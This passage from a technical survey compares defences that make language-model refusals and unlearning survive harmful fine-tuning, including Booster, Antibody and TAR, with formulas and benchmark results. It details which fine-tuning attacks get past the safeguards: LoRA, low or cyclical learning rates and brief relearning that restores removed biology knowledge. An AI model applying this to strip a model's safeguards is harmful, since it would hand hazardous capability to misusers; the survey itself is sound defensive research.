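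*Targeted Vaccine* found that perturbing fewer layers worked better than perturbing all of them. Perturbing only the first 20 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers gave 14.6% harmful answers, compared with 23.8% for all 32. The last ten layers also had small gradients on harmful answers, which suggested using gradient size to choose layers instead of trying every combination. The paper's method, T-Vaccine, measures the size of each layer's gradient on harmful data and samples eight layers at a time, with probabilities proportional to those sizes. It then perturbs and trains only the sampled layers.

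With 1,000 SST-2 examples, 10% of them harmful, T-Vaccine produced 15.0% harmful answers, compared with 30.9% for the undefended model. Its task accuracy was lower, at 92.4% compared with 95.0%. Drawing layers at random did no better than perturbing the first 20, so the main benefits are practical. Nobody has to search for the right layers, and training takes 23.5 GB of memory instead of Vaccine's 34.3 GB, which makes it possible on a consumer graphics card. With 40% harmful data, T-Vaccine still cut the rate of harmful answers from 79.2% to 48.3%. On Qwen2-7B, another open-weight model, there was almost no room for improvement, because the undefended model gave only 2.6% harmful answers after the same attack.

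Latent adversarial training searches a similar set of perturbations more thoroughly. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) adds a perturbation, again of limited length, to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of the model reads and adds to. It finds the perturbation by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a gradient step and shortens the perturbation if it is too long. In the targeted version, each prompt comes with a harmful and a harmless answer. The search pushes the model towards the harmful answer while the model learns to give the harmless one.

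Where the loss surface is curved, several search steps can find a more harmful perturbation than a single step can, but each step requires another pass. More search steps don't make the perturbation more like fine-tuning, because the trainer can choose a different perturbation for every prompt, whereas an attacker who changes the weights shifts the activations for all prompts at once. Perturbing activations may therefore prepare the model for shifts that no change of weights would cause, and the limit $\rho$ on the perturbation does not correspond to any particular number of fine-tuning steps.

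### Changing the weights

Perturbing the weights themselves removes that mismatch. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) did this in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, after noticing that fine-tuning weakens safe behaviour on some safety examples more than others. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on Alpaca with 10% harmful data and counted how often the model's answer to each of the provider's safety examples flipped from safe to harmful. They put examples whose answers flipped at least once in a "vulnerable" group. Mostly the same examples were vulnerable whichever task the customer's data came from, and the loss on them rose more steeply than on the others when the weights changed.

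Their method, VAA, computes a separate worst-case weight change for each group and trains on a mixture of two losses:

$$f_i(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_i(\theta + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \ell_i(\theta)}{\|\nabla \ell_i(\theta)\|}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on the safety examples in group $i$. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns to refuse and then learns to keep refusing when its parameters are perturbed. A sampler draws more often from the group whose loss is currently higher. Introducing the perturbation gradually also saves computation, and VAA needs about 1.5 times as many backward passes as ordinary training.

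Chen and colleagues attacked with full-parameter fine-tuning, whereas the other fine-tuning-service experiments described here used LoRA. With 10% harmful data, VAA lowered the average rate of harmful answers over four tasks from 34.5% to 24.8%, and average task performance rose from 56.2% to 56.8%. On SST-2, the harmful answer rate fell from 32.9% to 20.0%. Without the grouping it fell only to 26.4%, so about half of the gain came from the weight perturbation and half from training more on the fragile examples. Groups computed on a Llama model also worked for Qwen2.5-7B, which gave 22.1% harmful answers after the attack, compared with 33.1% without the defence.

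A worst-case weight change can protect missing knowledge as well as refusals. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, studied unlearning, in which a developer trains a model to lose particular knowledge. They first showed how easily it comes back. They took Zephyr-7B-beta, an open-weight chat model, and removed its knowledge of the WMDP biology questions with a standard unlearning method. One pass over as few as 20 to 60 of the removed examples then restored the knowledge. Their defence solves

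$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\; \ell_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\ell_{\text{forget}}$ is low when the model lacks the unwanted knowledge. The attacker's aim is the exact opposite of the defender's, so the worst $\delta$ is the short weight change that brings back most of the knowledge.

This is sharpness-aware minimisation applied to the forget loss alone. Other researchers developed the technique to help models generalise to new data. Fan and colleagues show that it lowers the curvature of the forget loss along its own gradient. They report that it and other ways of smoothing the loss surface consistently made unlearning harder to reverse on WMDP and on MUSE, a test of removing copyrighted text. Sharpness-aware minimisation also helped against adversarial prompts, which do not change the weights.

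### Booster: one harmful step

Most of these methods perturb the model in the direction that most damages the defender's own loss. A real attacker usually lowers a different loss, the one on harmful answers. Targeted latent adversarial training can push the activations that way, and Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, do the same with the weights. If $f$ is the loss on refusals and $h$ the loss on harmful answers, Booster minimises

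$$f(\theta) + \lambda\Big[\,h(\theta) - h\Big(\theta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}\Big)\Big]$$

The bracket measures how far the harmful loss drops when an attacker takes one gradient step of length $\alpha$. Since that step goes straight downhill, the bracket is approximately the largest drop available within a distance $\alpha$, so Booster also fits the shared formula. Each update has four parts:

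1. Compute the gradient of the refusal loss on a batch of safety examples.
2. Compute the gradient of the harmful loss on a batch of harmful answers.
3. Move the weights a distance $\alpha$ against that harmful gradient and compute the harmful gradient again.
4. Return to the original weights and update them against $\nabla f(\theta) + \lambda\,[\nabla h(\theta) - \nabla h(\theta')]$, where $\theta'$ are the weights from step 3.

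In a toy model with a single weight $w$ and harmful loss $h = w^2$, the loss and its gradient are both 4 at $w = 2$. A simulated attack step of length $\alpha = 0.1$ moves $w$ to 1.9 and lowers the harmful loss by 0.39, to 3.61. With Booster's default $\lambda$ of 5, the penalty is 1.95. The gradient at 1.9 is 3.8, so the penalty adds $5 \times (4 - 3.8) = 1$ to the defender's gradient and pushes $w$ down. At $w = 1$, the same attack step would lower the harmful loss by only 0.19.

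Step 4 uses the first-order approximation, which loses less here than it does for an ordinary gradient step. For an ordinary small step, the approximation keeps about half of the effect when attacker and defender share a loss. Booster's step has a fixed length, so changing the starting weights can only rotate it. Because the step already points in the steepest direction, a slight rotation hardly changes the drop in loss. The omitted term shrinks with $\alpha^2$, while the part Booster keeps shrinks only with $\alpha$.

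The toy model also shows a drawback of the penalty. The penalty pulls $w$ towards 0, where the harmful loss is flat because it is at its minimum. A model there would readily give harmful answers, and only the refusal loss keeps $w$ away from 0. Something similar happened in the real model. Over 10,000 steps of ordinary safety training, the loss on harmful answers rose from 1.58 to 3.92, but with Booster it rose only to 1.74. The Booster model learned to refuse about as well, yet it gave harmful answers a higher probability than the model trained without Booster did. Each attack step reduces the harmful loss by less, but the attack also starts from a lower loss.

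The obvious alternative is to train the model to have a high harmful loss after the step. Huang and colleagues tried this and found training very unstable. The loss exploded until the model repeated a single word regardless of the prompt. MLAC's reversed loss caused similar problems in language models.

The main Booster experiment aligned Llama-2-7B using 5,000 safety examples and 5,000 harmful ones, then simulated a customer fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from SST-2. Booster reduced the rate of harmful answers from 33.7% to 8.3%, and task accuracy was 93.2% with Booster and 93.1% without. When the harmful share was doubled to 20%, the rate of harmful answers was 25.5% with Booster and 61.7% without. With 2,500 examples and the original 10% share, the rates were 50.9% and 75.3%. On AlpacaEval, where the customer's task is to follow general instructions,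 Booster reduced the rate only from 40.7% to 36.7%.

Booster needs few harmful examples. Fifty brought the rate down to 5.1%, though 20 left it at 54.0%. It is much more sensitive to the step length. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the rate from 8.3% to 72.4%, far worse than with no defence. A provider has to choose this setting before knowing what customers will upload, and Huang and colleagues observed that the best settings differ between tasks.

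### What Antibody adds, and what it needs from the provider

*Antibody* combines a change to alignment training with a change to the customer's fine-tuning run. Its alignment stage starts from Booster's penalty, which it describes as the sharpness of the harmful loss, and adjusts the penalty's weight at every step:

$$\lambda_t = \max\Big\{0,\; \xi - \frac{\nabla L_{\text{sharp}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{align}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{sharp}}\|^2}\Big\}$$

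The weight falls, possibly to zero, if learning to refuse already flattens the harmful loss, and rises if the two goals conflict. The experiments set $\xi$ to 5 and the step length to 0.1, which gives the penalty the same strength as in Booster's default settings when the two gradients are at right angles.

The alignment stage also includes a refusal loss at attacked weights. The defender takes one harmful step, measures how likely the resulting model is to give a generic refusal to harmful prompts, and applies the gradient of this refusal loss to the original weights. This is the general two-level objective with a one-step attack. Booster lacks such a term, since its penalty is based on harmful answers and doesn't measure whether the attacked model still refuses.

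The fine-tuning stage gives each of the customer's examples a score

$$r = \log \frac{p(\text{customer's answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\text{refusal} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

and converts the scores in each batch into weights that sum to 1. For two examples, a harmless one with a score of 2 and a harmful one with a score of −2, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the harmful example has almost no influence on the update. The provider has to recompute these weights for every batch, which works only if the provider runs the training. Someone who downloads the model can fine-tune it with ordinary code, and this part of the defence disappears.

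The main test fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, of which 80% came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 20% were harmful. Without a defence, the model gave 23.9% harmful answers and solved 10.9% of the mathematics problems. The adaptive penalty alone reduced harmful answers to 13.0%. Adding weights to the customer's examples reduced them to 4.4%, and adding the refusal loss as well reduced them to 1.2%. With all three components, the model solved 15.1% of the mathematics problems.

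For open weights, the closest test adds the refusal loss to Booster without changing the customer's fine-tuning run. This lowered harmful answers from 9.1% to 5.3% with 1,000 examples, but raised them from 39.5% to 41.8% with 2,000 and from 44.5% to 48.5% with 2,500. The evidence for the adaptive penalty is also mixed. Compared with Booster's fixed weight, it lowered harmful answers from 15.9% to 9.0% when the task was sorting news articles by topic, but raised them from 9.1% to 13.0% on GSM8K. The alignment stage shrinks the gradients of harmful examples at the start of fine-tuning, as intended. This slows an open-weight attacker at first, but these results give little reason to expect harmful answers to stay as low as the full method's 1.2%.

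### How well the results hold up between papers

All these papers use similar tests, so readers can check the older defences against later measurements. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning Llama models with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, with SST-2 as the customer's task.

| Paper reporting the result | Harmful share | Undefended | Vaccine | Booster | Paper's newer method |
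|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vaccine* | 10% | 55.2 | 48.2 | – | – |
| *Targeted Vaccine* | 10% | 30.9 | 23.8 | – | 15.0 (T-Vaccine) |
| *Booster* | 10% | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 | – |
| *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* | 10% | 32.9 | 27.7 | 25.9 | 20.0 (VAA) |
| *Antibody* | 20% | 36.3 | 44.2 | 14.3 | 1.5 (both stages) |

Without a defence, the rate of harmful answers varies by more than 20 points between papers at the same share of harmful training data, so comparing defended models across papers is not very informative. Vaccine lowers the rate by five to seven points in four of the papers and raises it in the fifth. Booster's results vary most. Across all four tasks in their comparison, Chen and colleagues measured 34.8% harmful answers with Booster and 34.5% without any defence.

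One likely reason is the smaller amount of alignment data. Chen and colleagues used 2,000 alignment examples, whereas the Booster experiments used 5,000. In *Antibody*, Booster's rate on SST-2 fell from 34.1% with 1,000 alignment examples to 22.5% with 2,500 and 14.3% with 4,972. Full-parameter fine-tuning and a learning rate three times higher may also have made the attack harder to resist.

Overlapping data may also have inflated the earlier results. *Antibody* reports that the alignment, attack and evaluation examples overlap in the harmful dataset used for Booster, and it builds separate sets to avoid this. Booster still more than halved harmful answers on the separate sets, which suggests that the effect is real in this setting but depends on plentiful safety data.

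### What a short attack leaves out

Training against a bounded perturbation or a single attack step takes little compute and memory because the defender never has to run or store a training trajectory. Vaccine needs two passes per update, and Booster needs three. Aligning Llama-2-7B with Booster took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 hours for ordinary safety training.

Booster saves compute by simulating only one step of the attack, with length 0.1, and ignoring almost everything that follows. Suppose the customer applies rank-32 LoRA to the four attention matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, training about 34 million parameters. In the first step, the Adam optimiser changes each parameter by about the learning rate, 0.00001 in these experiments, so the weights move a distance of about 0.06. Two steps in the same direction would leave the region that Booster simulates, and the customer's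 run lasts 2,000 steps. Booster's benefit after such runs must therefore come from flatness that extends beyond that region.

The objective does not guarantee that it will. A harmful loss that stays level for a distance of 0.1 and then falls steeply receives almost the same penalty as one that stays level throughout. A one-step simulation also cannot represent changes of direction as the gradient changes, an optimiser's momentum, or an attacker who repeats the same examples until the model has learned them. It does cover the worst direction within its small region, at least approximately. Simulating a longer attack reaches further, but only along the paths that the defender runs.

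This may be an acceptable trade-off for a fine-tuning service, the setting for which most of these defences were meant. The provider chooses the learning rate and the number of steps, and the harmful examples are outnumbered by harmless ones. Harmful examples made up at most 20% of the fine-tuning data in the tests of Vaccine, VAA and Booster, 25% in those of Antibody, and 40% in those of T-Vaccine. Huang and colleagues defended the low shares in the Vaccine experiments by arguing that a provider's ordinary screening would more easily catch an upload with many harmful examples. Sharpness-aware unlearning is closer to the open-weight case, because its attacker trains directly on the knowledge that the developer tried to remove.

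When Booster or T-Vaccine fails in an independent sweep of open-weight attacks, it is therefore failing against attacks that its developers did not originally claim it would resist. A change of learning rate alone can weaken a defence. Even with Antibody's weighting of the customer's examples still in place, the model produced many more harmful answers once the learning rate reached ten times its default value. A provider can avoid that setting, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot stop others from using it.

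## TAR: simulating many steps of fine-tuning

Booster simulates one attack step for each update of the original weights. In Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), Tamirisa and colleagues simulate 64 steps per update to defend against attackers who have the model's weights. They applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in two ways. One makes the model lose knowledge related to weapons, with separate defended models for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The other tries to make refusals survive harmful fine-tuning.

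In both versions, the developer first installs an ordinary safeguard, which does not need to withstand fine-tuning, and then trains the safeguarded model against simulated attacks.

### The initial safeguard

For refusals, the first stage is simply the refusal training that Llama-3-8B-Instruct already has. For knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues use a method of their own called Random Mapping, which minimises

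$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,1 - \left|\frac{h_\theta(x)\cdot r(x)}{\|h_\theta(x)\|\,\|r(x)\|}\right|\,\right] + L_{\text{LM}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}})$$

Here $x$ is hazardous text, $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's hidden state at each token and layer, and $r(x)$ is a random vector that depends only on the token at that position. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the first term reaches zero when they point in the same direction. A hidden state that matches its random vector identifies the token but contains no information about its context. The second term is the usual prediction loss on harmless text.

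Random Mapping, the first stage, gives little protection against fine-tuning on its own. In a 2024 version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues report that it lowered the model's WMDP biology score to 27.3%, close to guessing, but that fine-tuning attacks then raised the score to 59.4% on average. Training with simulated attacks alone left the model scoring 47.3% before any real attack. In that version they credited Random Mapping with much of the resistance to later attacks as well as the low starting score, but in the final version, published in 2025, they credit it mainly with the low starting score.

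### Drawing many attacks from one run

The second stage is the two-level loop with the first-order approximation. For biology, each simulated attack is one of six, which combine three kinds of data with two learning rates. The data are biology text from a large general collection, a second biology dataset, or harmless text followed by hazardous text. The cybersecurity defence uses four attacks, and the chemistry defence uses nine, including some at a much lower learning rate and some on harmless text alone. Every simulated attack lasts 64 steps and fine-tunes all parameters with the AdamW optimiser.

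Like MLAC, TAR has to defend against attackers who stop early. The first 4 steps of a 64-step attack are themselves a 4-step attack, so Tamirisa and colleagues run one long attack and measure the tamper-resistance loss at points along the way, for example after every fourth step. This gives 16 attacked models in 64 steps per outer update, whereas separate attacks of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps would take 544. The idea comes from snapshot ensembles, a technique that collects several models from a single training run. The 16 attacks share their data and learning rate, so they are less varied than independent ones would be.

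All 16 measurements use the same batch of held-out examples, which makes the gradient less noisy. To save memory, the defender adds each measurement's gradient to a running total instead of keeping the records of all 16. The defender also moves the outer optimiser's state off the graphics processors while the attack runs. Knowledge removal takes 750 outer steps, with 48,000 simulated attack steps in total, while the refusal version takes 100 outer steps.

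When Tamirisa and colleagues compared simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, the longer ones generally kept a real attacker's loss high for more of a 1,000-step run. The benefit showed no sign of levelling off at 64 steps, but longer attacks take more compute to simulate, so 64 was a compromise.

### Why the loss is entropy

On Llama, MLAC's reversed cross-entropy loss made the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few simulated steps, but the attacker's loss was low for the rest of the run, so an attacker only had to keep fine-tuning.

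Tamirisa and colleagues instead maximise the entropy of the attacked model's predictions:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is highest when the model considers every token equally likely. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is $\log 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$. With this loss, the attacker's difficulties eventually extended over all 64 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the aim as flattening the attacker's loss curve at a high level, where the older loss only raised its starting point.

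High entropy is enough to defeat the attack, even though the attacker optimises a different quantity. If the entropy at some position is at least 11, the correct token's probability is at most about 9%, because a higher probability would leave too little for the other tokens to keep the entropy that high. A model in that state cannot write coherent hazardous text.

High cross-entropy at the end of the attack would also defeat it, so entropy's advantage must come from what training manages to achieve. Cross-entropy depends only on the correct token's probability and has no upper limit, so a model can push it very high by being confidently wrong. In an average over 16 measurements, a loss of 160 at one counts as much as a loss of 10 at all of them, so the defender can score well in training by disrupting only the start of the attack. Entropy has a maximum, which the model reaches at every step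 by outputting the uniform distribution. This can be only part of the explanation, because the comparison used a capped version of the cross-entropy loss and the problem persisted. The advantage of entropy is an experimental finding and has not been proved.

Maximising entropy does not work without the simulated attacks either. One comparison method in Tamirisa and colleagues' paper maximises the released model's entropy on hazardous text without simulating fine-tuning. After real attacks, that model scored 65.8% on the WMDP biology questions, only slightly below the undefended model's 70.5%.

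### The retain loss and the combined update

Forcing a model into uncertainty about cell biology can easily damage what it knows about everything else. The retain loss has one term for the model's outputs on harmless text and another for its internal signals:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \big\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The second term penalises any drift of the hidden states away from those of $\theta_0$, the model as it stood at the end of the first stage. The harmless text for the biology defence combines biology passages outside the hazardous topic with a set of ordinary instructions and answers. With attacked weights measured at every fourth step, the full update is

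$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\Big[\lambda_{\text{TR}} \cdot \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=4,8,\dots,64} \nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_k) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is the outer learning rate and the sum contains the first-order gradients.

The ratio of the two coefficients controls the trade-off between tamper resistance and general knowledge. In the 2024 version, weighting both losses equally gave a model that scored 62.5% on unrelated MMLU subjects and 40.8% on WMDP biology after attacks. Raising $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ to 4 lowered these scores to 54.9% and 31.3%. Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 for biology and cybersecurity and 3 for chemistry. The term for hidden states helps preserve general knowledge. Without it, the MMLU score fell to 49.6%, and the model also resisted attacks less well.

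### Results for weapons-related knowledge

The final version tests the biology model with 26 fine-tuning attacks and the other two with 24 each. The attacks last 500 steps by default, almost eight times as long as the simulated ones. Each score averages three runs with different random seeds. The last two columns give accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to the removed knowledge.

| Subject | WMDP, undefended | WMDP with TAR, before attack | WMDP with TAR, average after attacks | WMDP with TAR, after the best attack | MMLU, undefended | MMLU with TAR |
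|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 68 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 38 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 36 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

Guessing scores 25%, so on average the attacks restored about a fifth of the biology knowledge, a tenth of the chemistry and a sixth of the cybersecurity. TAR resisted the attacks much better than the four earlier methods Tamirisa and colleagues tested, which remove knowledge without simulating attacks. The most resistant of those scored 61.3% on biology after the attacks, 44.3% on chemistry and 41.3% on cybersecurity. Even harmless fine-tuning undid some of these methods. RMU, a widely used unlearning method, scrambles hidden states much as Random Mapping does. One run on harmless text brought its biology score back to 68%, while the same run left TAR at 24%.

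TAR substantially reduces the model's general knowledge. In the biology version, the MMLU score dropped by 12.6 points, which is 30% of the undefended model's margin over random guessing. Models defended with the four methods that don't simulate attacks lost about two points each. A developer competing with other open-weight models would find it hard to release one that had lost as much as the TAR model. The tests covered only a model with 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether a larger model would lose less.

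Tamirisa and colleagues tested whether harmless fine-tuning still worked by training the 2024 biology model on economics text for 800 steps. Its score on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2% and its WMDP biology score stayed at 24.0%, so the defence doesn't prevent all learning. But the learning rate was a tenth of the lowest one in the simulated biology attacks, so the test doesn't show whether harmless fine-tuning would also work at the simulated rates. If TAR blocks all learning at those rates, it is less selective than the economics result suggests.

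### Attacks the defence had not trained against

The biology results average 35.2%, but they split by kind of attack. Each kind had two variants, usually run at two learning rates.

| Attack on the biology model | WMDP biology score after each variant |
|---|---|
| Hazardous text from the same source as in training | 25, 25 |
| Harmless text only | 24, 24 |
| Held-out hazardous text | 24, 24 |
| Hazardous text, then harmless text | 30, 28 |
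| Smaller batches | 25, 28 |
| Larger batches | 26, 24 |
| Learning rate raised gradually at the start | 25, 25 |
| Plain gradient descent with momentum | 24, 25 |
| Schedule-free AdamW (a newer optimiser) | 25, 28 |
| Adadelta (an older optimiser) | 43, 44 |
| Learning rate that falls and restarts in cycles | 53, 52 |
| Much lower learning rate | 60, 61 |
| LoRA | 68, 62 |

Eighteen of the 26 attacks had almost no effect, but the other eight recovered much of the lost performance, scoring about 55% on average. An attacker can try several methods and keep the best result, so the highest score is the relevant one. That was 68%, from a LoRA attack, within three points of the undefended model.

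TAR did best against an attack that fine-tuned the model on text the defence had never seen, the standard corpus for unlearning the WMDP biology topics. After 500 steps the score was still at chance, while all four comparison methods ended at 65% or higher. So the protection doesn't depend on the exact documents in the simulated attacks. This evidence covers only biology, because Tamirisa and colleagues could not obtain held-out text of similar quality for the other two subjects. Most of the other attacks in the table change the training procedure but keep the text the defence had trained on.

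Changes to the procedure did much more damage. The low learning rate is the most informative case. Because Adam's steps scale with the learning rate, 500 steps at a tenth of the lowest simulated rate can move a weight about as far as 50 steps at that rate, which is less than the 64-step attacks in training could cover. The attack therefore succeeded by taking smaller steps, while staying within the distance that the defender had simulated. One possible explanation is that TAR shapes the loss around the starting weights so that steps of the simulated size cannot reduce it but smaller ones can. The result for the cyclical learning rate, which is near zero for part of the run, fits this explanation.

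In the other two subjects, the defences held about equally well whether or not they had trained against the low learning rate. Chemistry, with that training, held at 27% and 30%, and cybersecurity, without it, at 25% and 26%. Training against an attack may help, but something else about the biology model must also have made it vulnerable.

LoRA was among the most effective attacks in all three subjects. It raised the chemistry score to 38% and the cybersecurity score to 36%, both more than halfway from chance to the undefended model's score. No simulated attack used LoRA. This is the most serious gap in practice, because LoRA is also the method that a person with little hardware is most likely to choose.

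### Patching a known weakness

Tamirisa and colleagues expected that future work could easily close such gaps, and they had already had one success. An earlier model had failed against an attack that combined harmless and hazardous text in sequence. The 2024 version of their paper compares biology models trained with and without a simulated 64-step attack of this type. A 1,000-step version of the attack raised the WMDP biology score to 63.9% for the model trained without the simulated attack, while the score stayed at 24.7% for the model trained with it. The simulated and real attacks matched only loosely, since the simulated attacker trained on harmless text first and the real one on hazardous text first.

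The patch also helped against attacks it did not target. The average over all 28 attacks then in use fell by about 19 points, from 50.2% to 31.3%. A 39-point improvement on the two variants of the patched attack would account for less than three of those points.

This is the best evidence that simulating a wider set of attacks brings wider protection. It is weaker evidence that a defender can protect against every attack. The 2024 version already reported that TAR failed against LoRA, and the final version still reports this weakness. Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of the test attacks early on and added others after they broke intermediate versions of TAR. That is a sensible way to build a defence, but it means TAR was developed partly against its own test, so a new attack from outside might do better than the average in the table.

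### Making refusals last

Maximum entropy would be a poor goal for refusals, because the developer wants a harmful request to produce a clear refusal and not random tokens. Here the simulated attacker fine-tunes on harmful answers, and the defender applies the DPO loss to the attacked weights $\theta_k$:

$$L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_k) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_{\theta_k}(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{\theta_k}(y_h \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

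For a harmful prompt $x$, $y_r$ is a refusal and $y_h$ is a harmful answer. The model before TAR is $p_{\text{ref}}$, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is low if the attacked model favours the refusal over the harmful answer more than $p_{\text{ref}}$ does. For example, the loss is 0.13 if the quantity passed to $\sigma$ is 2, and rises to 2.13 if the attack drives that quantity to −2.

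By the last of the 100 outer steps of training, the attacked model preferred the refusal in nearly every pair, and this preference stayed level throughout the 64-step attack. Tamirisa and colleagues then trained the model for another 100 steps on ordinary instructions to restore some of its usefulness.

The results were different under real attacks, which used five variants of fine-tuning on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, with ten passes over the data, or roughly 170 to 340 steps. The table gives the attack success rate on HarmBench and the score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations from 1 to 10.

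| Model | MT-Bench before attack | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

An improvement of 8.6 points after fine-tuning is small, and Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the reported effect as only marginal. TAR also lowered conversational quality by nearly two points. More surprisingly, before any fine-tuning, the TAR model answered more than twice as many of the harmful test prompts as the original did. Tamirisa and colleagues say that they did not prioritise this figure and suggest combining TAR with a method that resists adversarial prompts. But most people who misuse a model will never fine-tune it, and this version of TAR makes misuse easier for them.

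Several things could explain why the model's preferences were nearly perfect in training but the attack success rate in the test was 63.9%. The real attacks were longer than those simulated in training and used different data. The DPO loss compares two given answers, so a model can learn to prefer a refusal to one particular harmful answer and still write a different harmful answer when it generates its own. The ability to answer harmful requests also remains in the model, as it does after any refusal training.

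### From thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa and colleagues first posted the paper on 1 August 2024 and released code and models six days later. They wrote in the 2024 version that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and the paper's strongest attacks ran for 5,000 steps on the held-out biology text. In one 1,000-step attack, the attacker's loss stopped improving after 200 steps and never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.1% for the correct token. Against an unlearning method without simulated attacks, the attacker needed fewer than 20 steps to reach a loss at which knowledge usually returns.

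On 14 October 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced in *tamper-resistance*, the project's code repository, that they had found contamination in the instruction-following data. This data is part of the harmless text used for the retain loss at every outer step, so the contamination could have affected the whole defence. The team corrected the dataset, trained a new biology model called TAR-Bio-v2, and asked other researchers to evaluate that one.

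The final version, dated 10 February 2025, makes a smaller claim. In the abstract, Tamirisa and colleagues write of "hundreds of steps", and their threat model gives 500 steps as its example, where the earlier text gave 1,000 to 5,000. They removed the 5,000-step attacks and replaced the conclusion that tamper resistance is "a tractable problem" with the statement that progress on it is possible.

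The biology model's average WMDP score after attacks rose from 31.3% in the 2024 version of the paper to 35.2% in the final one. Retraining on clean data is unlikely to be the only reason, because the comparison methods' scores rose too, even though the attacks had become shorter. For instance, the model trained to maximise entropy without simulated attacks went from 60.1% to 65.8%. The new tests were evidently harder, perhaps because the final version repeats each attack with different random seeds.

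In their 2025 evaluation paper, Qi and colleagues report that rerunning the original attacks with different random seeds was sometimes enough to break TAR, even on the corrected model.

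## Generated and reused attacks: AntiDote and PATCHER

TAR runs 64 steps of simulated fine-tuning for every update to the defended model, then discards the attacked copy. Two methods published in 2026 avoid most of this computation. AntiDote trains a second network to produce a harmful weight change in a single pass, without fine-tuning. PATCHER runs a long fine-tuning attack, but stores the resulting weight change and reuses it for a thousand updates.

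### AntiDote's attack generator

Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026), in *AntiDote*, simulate the attacker with a hypernetwork, a network whose output is a set of weights for another network. A different method with almost the same name, *Antidote*, removes harmful parameters after fine-tuning has taken place. In AntiDote, an attack on a harmful prompt takes three steps:

1. The defended model processes the prompt, and the hypernetwork receives the activations $X_l$ from a chosen layer $l$.
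2. An attention mechanism gives more weight to the activations most useful for the attack, and further layers combine them into a summary.
3. An output layer of the right dimensions turns the summary into two thin matrices, $U_l$ and $V_l$, whose product changes the weights of layer $l$.

If $\phi$ stands for the hypernetwork's own weights, the attack is

$$(U_l, V_l) = H_\phi(X_l), \qquad W_l' = W_l + V_l U_l$$

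The attack has the same form as a LoRA update, so the hypernetwork doesn't have to output millions of numbers for every layer. The attack also adapts to the defence, because it depends on the model's current activations.

Sanyal and colleagues point out that the first-order approximation gives a biased gradient, whereas every part of their attack is differentiable. The defender can therefore account for how the patch would change if the model's weights changed. But the gradient is exact only for the generated patch, and nothing in the training makes that patch resemble what real fine-tuning would produce. The patch can also differ from prompt to prompt, as in latent adversarial training, but fine-tuning produces a single weight change that applies to every prompt. AntiDote thus shares features with both the perturbation methods and the simulated attacks, and Zloczower and colleagues put it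 in one group in their table of defences and in the other in their text.

### AntiDote's losses and training order

The hypernetwork and the defender both learn from pairs of answers to a harmful prompt $x$, one safe ($y_s$) and one harmful ($y_h$). With the patch attached, the model's preference for the safe answer is

$$z = \log p_{\text{patched}}(y_s \mid x) - \log p_{\text{patched}}(y_h \mid x)$$

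The hypernetwork tries to lower $z$ and the defender tries to raise it:

$$L_{\text{attack}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma(-z), \qquad L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_D) = -\log \sigma(z)$$

These are DPO losses without the reference model used in TAR's version. The defender's weights $\theta_D$ are themselves LoRA matrices on top of a frozen base model. The losing side gets the larger gradient, which helps keep the contest balanced.

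Because $z$ measures only a difference, a patch can lower it by making the refusal very unlikely, without making the model any better at writing harmful answers. The defender may then spend part of its training on patches that break the model and would be useless to a real attacker.

Training alternates between the two sides. For $k$ updates, the defender's weights stay fixed while the hypernetwork learns to attack the current model. For the next $k$ updates, the hypernetwork stays fixed while the defender minimises

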